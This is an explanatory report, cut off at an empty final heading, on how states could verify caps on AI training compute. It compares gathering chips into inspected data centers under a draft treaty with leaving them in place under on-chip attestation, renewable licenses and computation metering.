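# Gathering AI chips into inspected sites or governing them where they are: two ways to verify limits on computing power

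## What a limit on AI compute is, and what checking it requires

A limit on AI compute caps the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI model, or that anyone may hold in one cluster of machines. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have proposed such limits as the core of an international agreement, mostly because they fear that AI systems much more capable than today's could escape human control. No such agreement exists. If states signed one, each would want a way to check that the others were complying. They could check the hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized processors that very few firms can make.

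### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), sold mainly by Nvidia, though Google designs its own type, the TPU. Operators mount the chips in servers and connect the servers with fast cables to form a cluster, in which thousands of chips can work on one job. The building that houses the chips, with its power supply and cooling, is a data center. Developers can also spread one job over several data centers. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips rather than rely on spotting secret buildings. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task.

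The chips are used for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Most chips that can do inference can also train, as MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart study notes, so counting chips is not enough to verify that their owner has kept to a cap on training.

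Training runs are usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations they use. FLOP is a proxy for the trained model's capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would rather limit those capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, and afterwards it may be too late. A developer can estimate the FLOP in advance, but the amount needed for a given level of capability falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take a tenth as much in a little over two years, and a fixed cap would allow steadily more capable systems.

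FLOP is a total. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, and describes a chip or a cluster rather than a training run. Because chips differ in speed, proposals often convert them into H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues fix the unit at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is close to 10¹⁵. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one such chip, kept busy all year, performs

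10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP.

The figure is approximate, because chips in a real run spend some of their time waiting for data, while arithmetic on shorter numbers goes faster. But it makes the proposed caps easier to picture. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 32 chip-years, which could be 32 chips running for a year or 1,000 chips running for twelve days. MIRI gives a matching figure of 16 H100s running for 730 days.

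### How high the cap would be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. The lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵ FLOP in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). The highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, appears in both *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. The last two columns below use the conversion for one H100.

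| Proposal | Cap on a training run | H100 chip-years | Time to reach it on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 32 | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 320 | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 32,000 | 3 years |

People who share the same worry propose limits a thousandfold apart because they treat ignorance differently. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, the cap should be well below the current frontier. The draft agreement would have banned the training of models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require monitoring from 10²² FLOP upward. Aguirre allows far more computation for training but adds a second limit, on the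 speed at which an AI system may run. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sets this limit at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the output of about 100,000 H100s.

Existing laws also contain FLOP thresholds, but these determine which models carry extra legal duties and don't cap compute. As a reader noted in a comment under MIRI's post, the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶.

A low cap is also harder to check. MIRI concedes that 100,000 chips working on a 10²⁶ run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10²⁴ run, and says it gave this little weight. Another commenter there thought superintelligence might take as little as 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 27 hours on a single H100. If that were right, no inspectorate could enforce a compute limit, so the whole approach assumes it is wrong.

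Negotiators would also have to decide what computation counts toward the total. Aguirre counts data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). If a small model is trained on the output of a larger one, he also counts the larger model's training. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. Without such a rule, a developer could split one large training run into several that each stay under the limit.

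Countries could also agree to something weaker than a cap. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a case in which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes starting with audited reports of how AI companies divide their computing power between research and serving customers. These agreements avoid a ban, but most of the difficulty of checking compliance remains. Lifland argues that a company can evade almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

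### Three tasks for the verifier

The verifier is whoever checks compliance, whether an international inspectorate, another state or a regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work into three tasks: preventing misuse of known chips, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding hidden chips.

With known chips, the owner cooperates, at least on the surface, and has to show that the chips did only permitted work. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, the data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests samples of the register, and the two then work out whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for an illegal run. The lower the cap, the more of the chips' capacity the verifier must account for. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days. To rule out a violation at that site in that month, the verifier must account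 for a little over 60 percent of that capacity if the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, and 96 percent if it is 10²⁴. Unexplained hours in other months and at other sites add to the total, so the share it must account for in practice is higher.

The verifier follows each newly made chip from the factory to a place where it can monitor the chip's use. It must also compare the number of chips manufactured with the number declared, exported, retired or destroyed, a check called production reconciliation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today because so few companies could supply someone trying to cheat. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

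The remaining task is to find chips that their owners acquired before the agreement and never declared. If the verifier controls new production, the search is limited to the stock that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect this task to be the first to fail as caps are lowered, because small facilities leave few traces. Even a search that finds most of the chips may still leave too many, since Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. One percent of them, if each matched an H100 and one owner could link them all, would reach even the 10²⁷ cap in about two months.

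A violator can use both hidden and declared machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a developer who does forbidden research on a secret cluster and then uses the results in a larger training run on monitored chips. An inspector who checked only the size of the declared run would find no violation.

### Firmware, signing keys and attestation

Some ways of carrying out these tasks rely on the chips themselves and need ordinary computer security, such as signed firmware. Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a chip or its circuit board, that starts the hardware and sets what it can do. A signing key is a secret number used to attach a code, called a signature, to any message. Anyone with the matching public number can check the signature, but only the key's holder can produce one. Manufacturers sign their firmware so that a chip will load the genuine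 version and reject an altered one.

In attestation, a chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity, software or activity, which a distant verifier can then check. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper bound on the distance between them. An operating license is a signed permission that the chip needs to keep working and that somebody must renew. The control key is the secret key used to sign licenses or firmware, and whoever holds it can decide which chips run.

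All of this depends on keeping the keys secret. An owner who extracted a chip's private key could use another computer to impersonate the chip and fake its location. Scher and Thiergart treat this as the main security problem for remote checks. MIRI adds that the makers of current chips did not design their defenses to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key. Stealing a control key would be worse, because the thief could issue valid licenses to every chip that accepts that key.

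### Two approaches

One approach is consolidation. States report their AI chips to the verifier, move small holdings into declared sites, and put large data centers under monitoring in place. Inspectors count the chips, install cameras and watch what goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could begin such inspections at once with existing technology. States must give foreign inspectors continuing physical access.

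The other approach leaves chips with their owners and uses on-chip controls, which are functions in the chip, its firmware or its module that report on or restrict the chip's use. These controls might verify roughly where a chip is, report how much computation it has done, or stop it when its license runs out. Far fewer inspectors would need to enter buildings, but much of the technology is unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty hardware mechanisms by feasibility and finds that those a treaty needs most, including on-chip FLOP metering and hardware off-switches, are still at the research stage.

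The two approaches overlap. By Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues calls for consolidation. In that draft, Scher and colleagues also envision on-chip controls later taking over part of the inspectors' work.

Most such controls in use today serve export control, so progress on them can look more relevant to a treaty than it is. In export control, one state polices the goods its own companies sell abroad. It sets the terms alone, opens none of its own data centers to inspection in return, and worries mainly about smugglers and buyers who resell. In March 2026, The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reported on a draft American rule of this kind. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid needing a license if the exporter monitored the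 chips and the buyer ran software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster. The Chip Security Act, a US measure on location checks for exported chips, is another example.

Verifying a treaty between rivals is harder. The suspected cheat may be a government with its own intelligence service and chip laboratories, and each side must trust a mechanism that the other side's companies may have built. A location check that would expose a reseller could fail against such a government. Scher and Thiergart concede that export controls and tight security around American models might make an international agreement unnecessary for a time.

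One test of either approach is therefore how much computation a determined state could hide or misreport before anyone noticed. Another is how intrusive it is, because inspectors who can see enough to rule out a forbidden training run may also learn commercial or military secrets. Governments have given up agreements over smaller intrusions. In 1963, according to War on the Rocks, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed on-site inspections.

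The last test is how much power a system gives whoever runs it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse centralized AI infrastructure for authoritarian ends. On-chip controls carry a similar danger. Under Aguirre's plan, large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and whoever controlled that governor could withhold permission.

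## The case for gathering chips into inspected sites

The case for consolidation starts from the weakness of the controls in today's chips. Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, make it most fully in the draft agreement they published in November 2025. They think a verifier cannot yet rely on what a chip reports about itself if its owner is suspected of cheating. In a guarded building, inspectors can count the chips, watch whether any leave and check whether they have power, without depending on electronics that the owner may have altered. Article V of the draft therefore requires states to bring their chips into declared sites, and Article VII requires them to let inspectors check what the chips do there.

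### Why guard the building

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) says that chips that report in detail on their own work would be ideal. He thinks current chips are not secure enough for this when a state owns them. Scher and colleagues also point out that existing chips have no firmware for tracking their location, so the owner would have to install it, and an owner with something to hide could refuse.

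They expect it to take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could hold off a capable state, based on estimates by Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This assumes that the state would attack the controls in secret and would suffer badly if caught. Manufacturers would then need more time to build new chips or retrofit old ones. Retrofitting might take only a year or two if the verifier already knew where the chips were, so gathering the chips now would make on-chip controls easier to introduce later.

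The draft also argues that consolidation helps deter breakout, an open attempt to build superintelligence before other states can stop it. Governments can watch and disable chips more easily when the chips are in a few known places, and a state that expects others to disable its chips has less reason to attempt a breakout.

Scher and colleagues see destroying the world's existing AI chips as the only alternative that would work with present technology. That would make breakout take much longer, because a violator would first have to build a chip industry. They decided against it because people could no longer run existing AI models, which the draft lets them keep doing.

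### Declaration and the search for small holdings

Each state would begin by declaring its clusters. Article V covers any linked or co-located set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The state would register where the chips are, their type, number and serial numbers, and how they connect to one another, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The register would go to the Coalition Technical Body, an international staff that would coordinate the inspections. The United States and China would oversee this body through an Executive Council and also run their own checks. An earlier treaty text, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives oversight to a single international agency.

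For the largest data centers, the declaration mostly confirms what other governments already know, since companies often announce these projects themselves. Small clusters take more work to find, so the domestic authorities would make reporting compulsory and compare the reports with the sales records of chip makers, server builders and distributors. They could also interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and pose as buyers or sellers to catch illegal traders. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying people to come forward. A government could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them to a declared site. It could buy broken chips too, at a lower price, so that nobody repaired them for use elsewhere.

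Foreign inspectors would accompany the domestic authorities and could check samples of the sales records. But the authors are less sure of this stage than of any other part of consolidation. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, and they concede that oversight might not be enough if a government deliberately undermined its own search. Scher pointed out that China may say it told its citizens to hand in their chips, but Washington would not know whether they had. Guarding the sites does not control chips that never enter them, so the case for consolidation depends on how well this search and the foreign intelligence behind it work.

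### Moving, counting and sealing

A state must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice and get its approval before moving any chips. Inspectors may watch the transfer, and they have access to transport hubs. The technical body can also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the shipment at each point. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report as soon as it can. The technical body then checks that the transfer went as described.

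At the declared site, inspectors compare the delivery with the register. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, includes a proposal that every AI chip carry a unique identifier for this purpose. Inspectors would also add up the site's computing power and confirm that it holds only approved chip models. Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent from arms control, where inspectors made a limited number of visits to count the warheads on deployed missiles. The comparison works well for counting chips but helps less afterwards, because inspectors can have a correct count without knowing what the chips are computing.

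Inspectors can then seal cabinets and doors. A broken seal shows that someone has opened one, though seals won't keep anyone out. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. They would also treat a broken chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so that an owner can't write off good chips as scrap and run them somewhere else.

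### Inspectors, cameras and exits

Data centers already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors would more likely install their own. These cameras would point at the chips and show whether anyone removed or swapped one, or changed the cables between them. At first, inspectors would also have continuing physical access. To keep this practical, the draft suggests a team should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state spreads its chips over too many places, the technical body can tell it to consolidate them further.

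Some private businesses already have permanent government inspectors. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present. These inspectors work for the business's own government, though, while some of the inspectors under the draft would work for a rival government.

The main precedent for guarding the exits is the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, the treaty allowed inspections at certain former missile factories. Inspectors could watch the perimeter and gates, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and X-ray some of them, but they did not go inside the factories. Chips are harder to guard this way because a person could carry several out in a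 bag. Guards would have to search people as well as trucks, and they would depend much more on the cameras inside.

A trained model can also leave a site through a network cable, without any chip being moved. Scher and Thiergart note that the two sides may therefore want to monitor the site's network traffic jointly.

The verifier still has to find out what the chips inside the perimeter are doing. Article VII allows it to measure power, heat and network traffic, to rerun some of the operator's declared work, and to slow the connections between chips so that the chips can serve users but cannot easily train a large model. None of these methods is certain to work, and Scher described the research on them as early-stage.

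Article VII also allows an exception that weakens the whole case for gathering chips. At sites that are sensitive for national security, foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues include this exception to make the agreement easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept. But a government planning a forbidden training run would probably choose one of these sites, where the verifier would again depend more on devices than on inspectors.

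### Switching off what nobody can check

If the technical body decides that no available method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off. Inspectors, or some other approved method, then keep confirming that they stay off. The verifier does not have to trust the chips or accept a doubtful measurement, because it can insist on a shutdown instead. Since a shutdown deprives the owner of computing power, the owner has a reason to cooperate with better monitoring.

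A shutdown is also much easier to check than a workload. Scher and Thiergart describe one version in which the operator disconnects the entire data center from its main and backup power. The verifier can confirm this from outside by measuring how much electricity the site draws, and perhaps by thermal imaging, provided it knows about every generator on the premises. In the other version, the operator unplugs only the AI servers, and cameras or inspectors confirm it. To leave no doubt, the operator could take the chips out of the racks and stack them on a table.

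Cutting power to a whole building also stops any other computing done there, which might include services people depend on. Scher and Thiergart give this as a reason to house AI chips apart from unrelated computers. Article V also calls for states to avoid mixing the two, because this could make it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. Scher and colleagues admit that the two often share buildings today and that separating them might cause more problems than it prevents.

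### What moves, what stays and what it costs

Most of the world's AI chips would probably not move. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become declared sites in place if the operator can install the required security and monitoring. Their owners keep them and may keep running permitted work, such as inference with older models. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents must move to a manageable number of secure facilities. Their owners keep title to the chips and use them over the network, much as cloud computing customers already do. The draft does not assign clusters between these sizes to either group, and their treatment would presumably depend on how well inspectors could secure each building.

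Gathering chips into inspected sites would change little for a company that already rents its computing. It would matter more to a laboratory that keeps its machines in-house to protect confidential data, because those data would pass through a building with cameras and foreign inspectors.

Consolidation may also have to wait while developers build more capacity at the receiving sites, as Scher and colleagues concede. They do not estimate the cost, but other figures indicate the scale. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. If a tenth of the 20.2 million chips in the count they cite had to move, and each resembled an H100, the receiving sites would need about 2 gigawatts of capacity, equal to 200 data centers of 10 megawatts each. The chips' old buildings would use correspondingly less electricity, so total demand need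 not rise, but most of their cooling and power equipment would stay behind.

The draft estimates that 16 H100s cost $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 a chip. At that price, buying all two million chips would cost a government roughly $63 billion. Letting owners keep their chips avoids most of that expense. Scher and colleagues suggest that if an American owner refused to cooperate, the government could rely on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets it take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

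Monitoring equipment may cause a further delay. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and that manufacturing enough sensors to monitor them could take many months or a couple of years. The number of chips is now several times higher. Until a declared site received its sensors, the chips there would need closer attention from inspectors or would have to stay off.

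### How fast states would have to do it

Under Article V, states have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate, list and consolidate every covered cluster. The notes to the article offer a staged alternative, in which states would declare and centralize all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within the first 10 days and all sites above 10,000 in the next 30, with smaller clusters to follow. An appendix on locating chips gives a third schedule, which is faster for big sites and much slower for small ones. The table compares the three schedules with how long the smallest cluster in each size range would need to reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

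| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Article V | Staged option in the notes | Schedule in the appendix | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | Day 120 | Day 10 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| Over 10,000 | Day 120 | Day 40 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| Over 1,000 | Day 120 | No date given | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 120 | No date given | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Day 120 | No date given | Year 2 | 2 years |

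The schedule in the appendix follows the last column closely. For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, monitoring begins shortly before the smallest cluster in each range could finish a forbidden run started on the first day. Larger clusters in a range may have time to finish one before monitoring begins. A cluster with 9,000 chips could reach the cap in 31 hours but would have until day 10. The staged option in the notes is far looser, since a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 86 times the capped amount of computation in its ten days without monitoring.

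A small number of large sites hold most of the chips, so a modest team of inspectors could cover most of the world's capacity early on by starting with those sites. Scher and colleagues would send personnel to the major data centers on the first day to keep anyone from smuggling chips out, and would use aircraft to watch for suspicious activity.

They acknowledge, however, that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers. Because smaller clusters have later deadlines, owners could also gain time by splitting up their chips. On the appendix's schedule, someone who split 1,500 chips into sixteen groups of fewer than 100 would postpone the deadline from day 10 to the second year. Article V forbids breaking up a cluster to avoid the rules, but inspectors would have to notice the split while they were busy elsewhere.

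A single deadline of 120 days would remove that incentive, but it may be impossible to meet if receiving sites still have to be built. States could ease the conflict by storing chips unpowered and under seal until there was room for them, though owners could not use them in the meantime. Scher and colleagues would prefer that governments prepare the receiving sites, train inspectors and track all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. That would help, but a government that intends to cheat can start hiding chips when negotiations begin, months or years before the first deadline.

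### Whether shutdown works as a last resort

Koopmanschap and Barten expect declared sites to remain effective even if monitoring works less well than hoped, because they can still be reliably shut down completely. The operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. This is technically sound, but the operator answers to the host state, which also controls the power lines, the roads and the police. Koopmanschap and Barten leave conflicts over sovereignty out of their analysis and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their claim therefore covers only a host state that agrees to a shutdown.

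Switching chips off works very well for a government that wants to show it is complying, and rivals can confirm it with simple instruments. But a government that has decided to break the agreement can send the inspectors home, cover the cameras and reconnect the power. The inspectors cannot prevent this and can only raise the alarm, though their departure would itself be an unmistakable warning.

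How useful the alarm is depends on the cap and the size of the site. According to MIRI, the draft's dispute procedure gives a state five days to respond to an inquiry. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 43 times the draft's cap. Under the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP preferred by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, the same site would need almost four months to exceed the limit, which would give other governments time to respond. Scher and colleagues can answer that their cap is deliberately low, so a state that has just passed it is still some way from superintelligence, though nobody knows how far.

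The verifier could gain some time by making a restart slow. An operator can quickly restore power to an intact data center, but chips stacked on tables have to go back into racks and be rewired. Moving the networking equipment to another site would lengthen the delay. These steps also make it more expensive to return the chips to permitted use, so states would resist them for any shutdown they expected to be short.

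Under the draft's rules, the technical body decides when chips must be turned off, but each member of the Executive Council can veto the body's decisions, and the first members are the United States and China. Read literally, this lets either country block a shutdown of its own data centers. This last resort would then be least dependable in the two countries with the most AI chips, though they might refuse to sign without a veto.

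A state can also leave under Article XV, but it must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over its covered chips or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would bind a determined government, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. A government that left to race for superintelligence would have even less reason to surrender its chips.

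The draft's notes list stronger measures that the draft does not impose. States could place key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. That would directly address the problem of a suspected cheat controlling the site, but a great power would have to keep a strategic asset abroad. The United States and China could also install off-switches in each other's clusters.

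The draft goes a little way toward the second idea. Its Article VII lists remote deactivation among the verifier's permitted methods, which would let the Executive Council disable chips when it could not confirm compliance. Article VII of the treaty text for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no such provision. A remote switch could still work after the inspectors had left, but only if the host's engineers had not managed to disable it first. It would need chips that can resist tampering by the state that owns them, and Scher and colleagues proposed consolidation because such chips do not yet exist.

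## The case for leaving chips in place under built-in controls

Researchers who favor on-chip controls accept that today's chips could not withstand tampering by a state that owns them. They argue that manufacturers can harden the chips, and that a chip can stay where it is if it can prove what it has done. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, sets out the general case. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, published designs for several of the controls in the same month. In the most ambitious version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks its work.

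### What the chips would do in place of inspectors

Petrie and colleagues start from the risk that a rival's inspectors will learn secrets while checking compliance. A neutral body could inspect everything and report only whether a state had complied, but it would be very hard to find one that all the major powers trusted. A device beside the chip could do the same job. It would have access to every detail of the work but release only a signed conclusion, for example that a certain model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

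The device could also enforce a rule by blocking forbidden jobs. This would work even on owners whom punishment does not deter, such as a terrorist group or a very powerful state. Because the rules would be software, governments could change them without negotiating a new treaty or moving any chips.

CNAS adds that chip companies could have commercial reasons to develop the security features. Export controls cost American companies sales, so Washington could encourage them to pay for the development by promising looser controls on chips with approved features. Customers who want to protect their own models and data already create demand for some of the same features. A treaty could then build on technology that industry had developed for other purposes.

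Some familiar products already work in a similar way. iPhones block unauthorized apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But CNAS shares MIRI's doubt that such features would hold against a well-funded attacker. Petrie and colleagues also expect early versions of their device to need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors would make random visits instead of staying at the site.

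### Attestation of identity and firmware

Most of the other controls depend on attestation, the chip's signed report about itself. To make this possible, the manufacturer burns a unique private key into the chip at the factory and keeps the matching public key. Secure boot checks the firmware's signature each time the chip starts. A counter that can only go up stores the oldest firmware version the chip will accept, so the chip's owner cannot go back to a version with a known flaw.

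Nvidia's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and signed reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 also has the counter. If the reports do not yet include the counter's value, Nvidia might be able to add it.

A report of this kind proves which chip produced it and that the chip's firmware is genuine, but not what the chip has been computing. To prove that, the chip also needs a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. The H100 has one, but in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that the versions on GPUs could not yet cover a job spread over several GPUs, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. This limit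 matters a great deal because a leading training run uses thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated it a year later based on the same 2025 work, so newer chips may already have overcome it.

### An operating license from issue to expiry

An authority cannot reliably switch off a distant chip by sending it a stop signal, because the owner can block the message. The owner cannot forge a signed license, however, so Petrie and colleagues consider refusing to renew the license the only dependable way to switch off a chip remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the mechanism into the license, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

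Petrie designed an offline version, in which the chip contacts nobody while it works. His sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time closely. Assume a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The license then lasts 500,000 seconds, just under six days, and allows at most 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It would work as follows:

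1. The owner reads the chip's device ID and sends it to the regulator with an application. If the chip has no internet connection, an email or a web form is enough.
2. The regulator approves the application and writes a small file containing the device ID, a license number (say 42) and the allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles. It signs the file with its control key and sends it to the owner, perhaps through the chip maker's servers.
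3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the device ID is its own and that 42 is higher than the number of any license it has used. It then records 42 in protected memory, so the owner cannot load the same file again.
4. The chip adds the allowance to its meter and works normally while the meter counts down. After three days of continuous use, about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ cycles remain. If the owner switches the chip off, the unused part is lost.
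5. Just before the end of the sixth day, the meter reaches zero. The chip halts and looks for license 43. If the regulator has not issued one, the chip reports that it has no license and refuses to compute.

RAND's version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal speed instead of stopping it. An owner of 10,000 unlicensed H100s would still have the computing power of 100, enough to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in 117 days. The idea has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of Intel processors when a customer buys a license.

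A license limits what one chip can do, but a training run uses many chips. If 10,000 chips each held Petrie's sample license, they could perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before any of them had to renew, five times the cap in the draft. To prevent this, the regulator would have to issue licenses lasting less than 28 hours. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues describe renewable licenses as a pause button for AI development, but the pause would begin only once the outstanding licenses had run out. Owners could delay it by saving up licenses. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its earlier ones.

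Short licenses may not suit existing hardware. Petrie would record used licenses in the same kind of one-way memory that protects the firmware version, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each license used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years would need licenses lasting 18 days. In that time, 10,000 chips could exceed the draft's cap sixteenfold. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply. The chip would not need to record old licenses, but its owner would have to contact the regulator more often.

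Petrie's design needs only new firmware if the chip already has secure boot and suitable memory. He expects it to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics chips in 2021, because the chip does not have to tell one kind of work from another. The design would still be vulnerable to physical attack.

His later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would have to be built into new chips. Thousands of small security blocks would sit across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip cannot work without. Each block would generate a random number, accept only a license signed for that number, and shut down its piece of circuitry when the license's allowance ran out. An attacker who disabled one block would still have to disable the others. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would total 400 million transistors,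 half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

### Metering the computation

A license based on cycle counts needs only a simple meter. A verifier checking a compute limit also wants to know how many operations went into a particular model. Current GPUs track many useful quantities, including operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips and energy. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, says that a budget must use a unit the hardware can count, such as FLOP or running time.

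A verifier can calculate an upper bound on FLOP from a chip's cycle count by assuming that the chip always worked at full speed. This is safe for the verifier but unfair to an honest owner, because it overstates the work of chips that spend part of their time waiting for data. Counting operations directly would be fairer, but it would require more complicated meters and leave more to tamper with.

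Petrie and colleagues would use signed receipts to track the operations in a training run. If chips A, B and C contribute 3 × 10²⁰, 4 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to an intermediate result, each attaches a receipt to its part of the work. The next chip adds these amounts to its own and passes on a new receipt with its result. At the end, the devices can reduce the whole chain to a single statement that the model took less than a certain amount of computation. They must also record where each contribution came from, or they would count a step twice when combining two results that both depend on it.

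The same receipts can help show that no forbidden run took place. If signed receipts for permitted work and idle time accounted for all but 2 percent of the computing that 10,000 H100s can do in thirty days, the remaining 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be half of what a run at the draft's cap requires. The devices would do this calculation themselves and the verifier would see only the conclusion, unlike in Scher and Thiergart's method.

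A developer could still try to get around the count by doing much of the computation elsewhere and bringing in the result disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues think engineers can probably solve this. They are less confident about systems built from several separate networks, each trained under the limit and combined afterwards. Such a system should be weaker than a single network trained with the same total computation, so a lower limit would help. Regulators could also look for developers who run many similar jobs at once.

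The counters in shipped GPUs are not ready for this role. Their makers intended them for finding faults and improving performance, and owners can access them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them good enough only for domestic rules where companies cooperate.

### Limits on how many chips can work together

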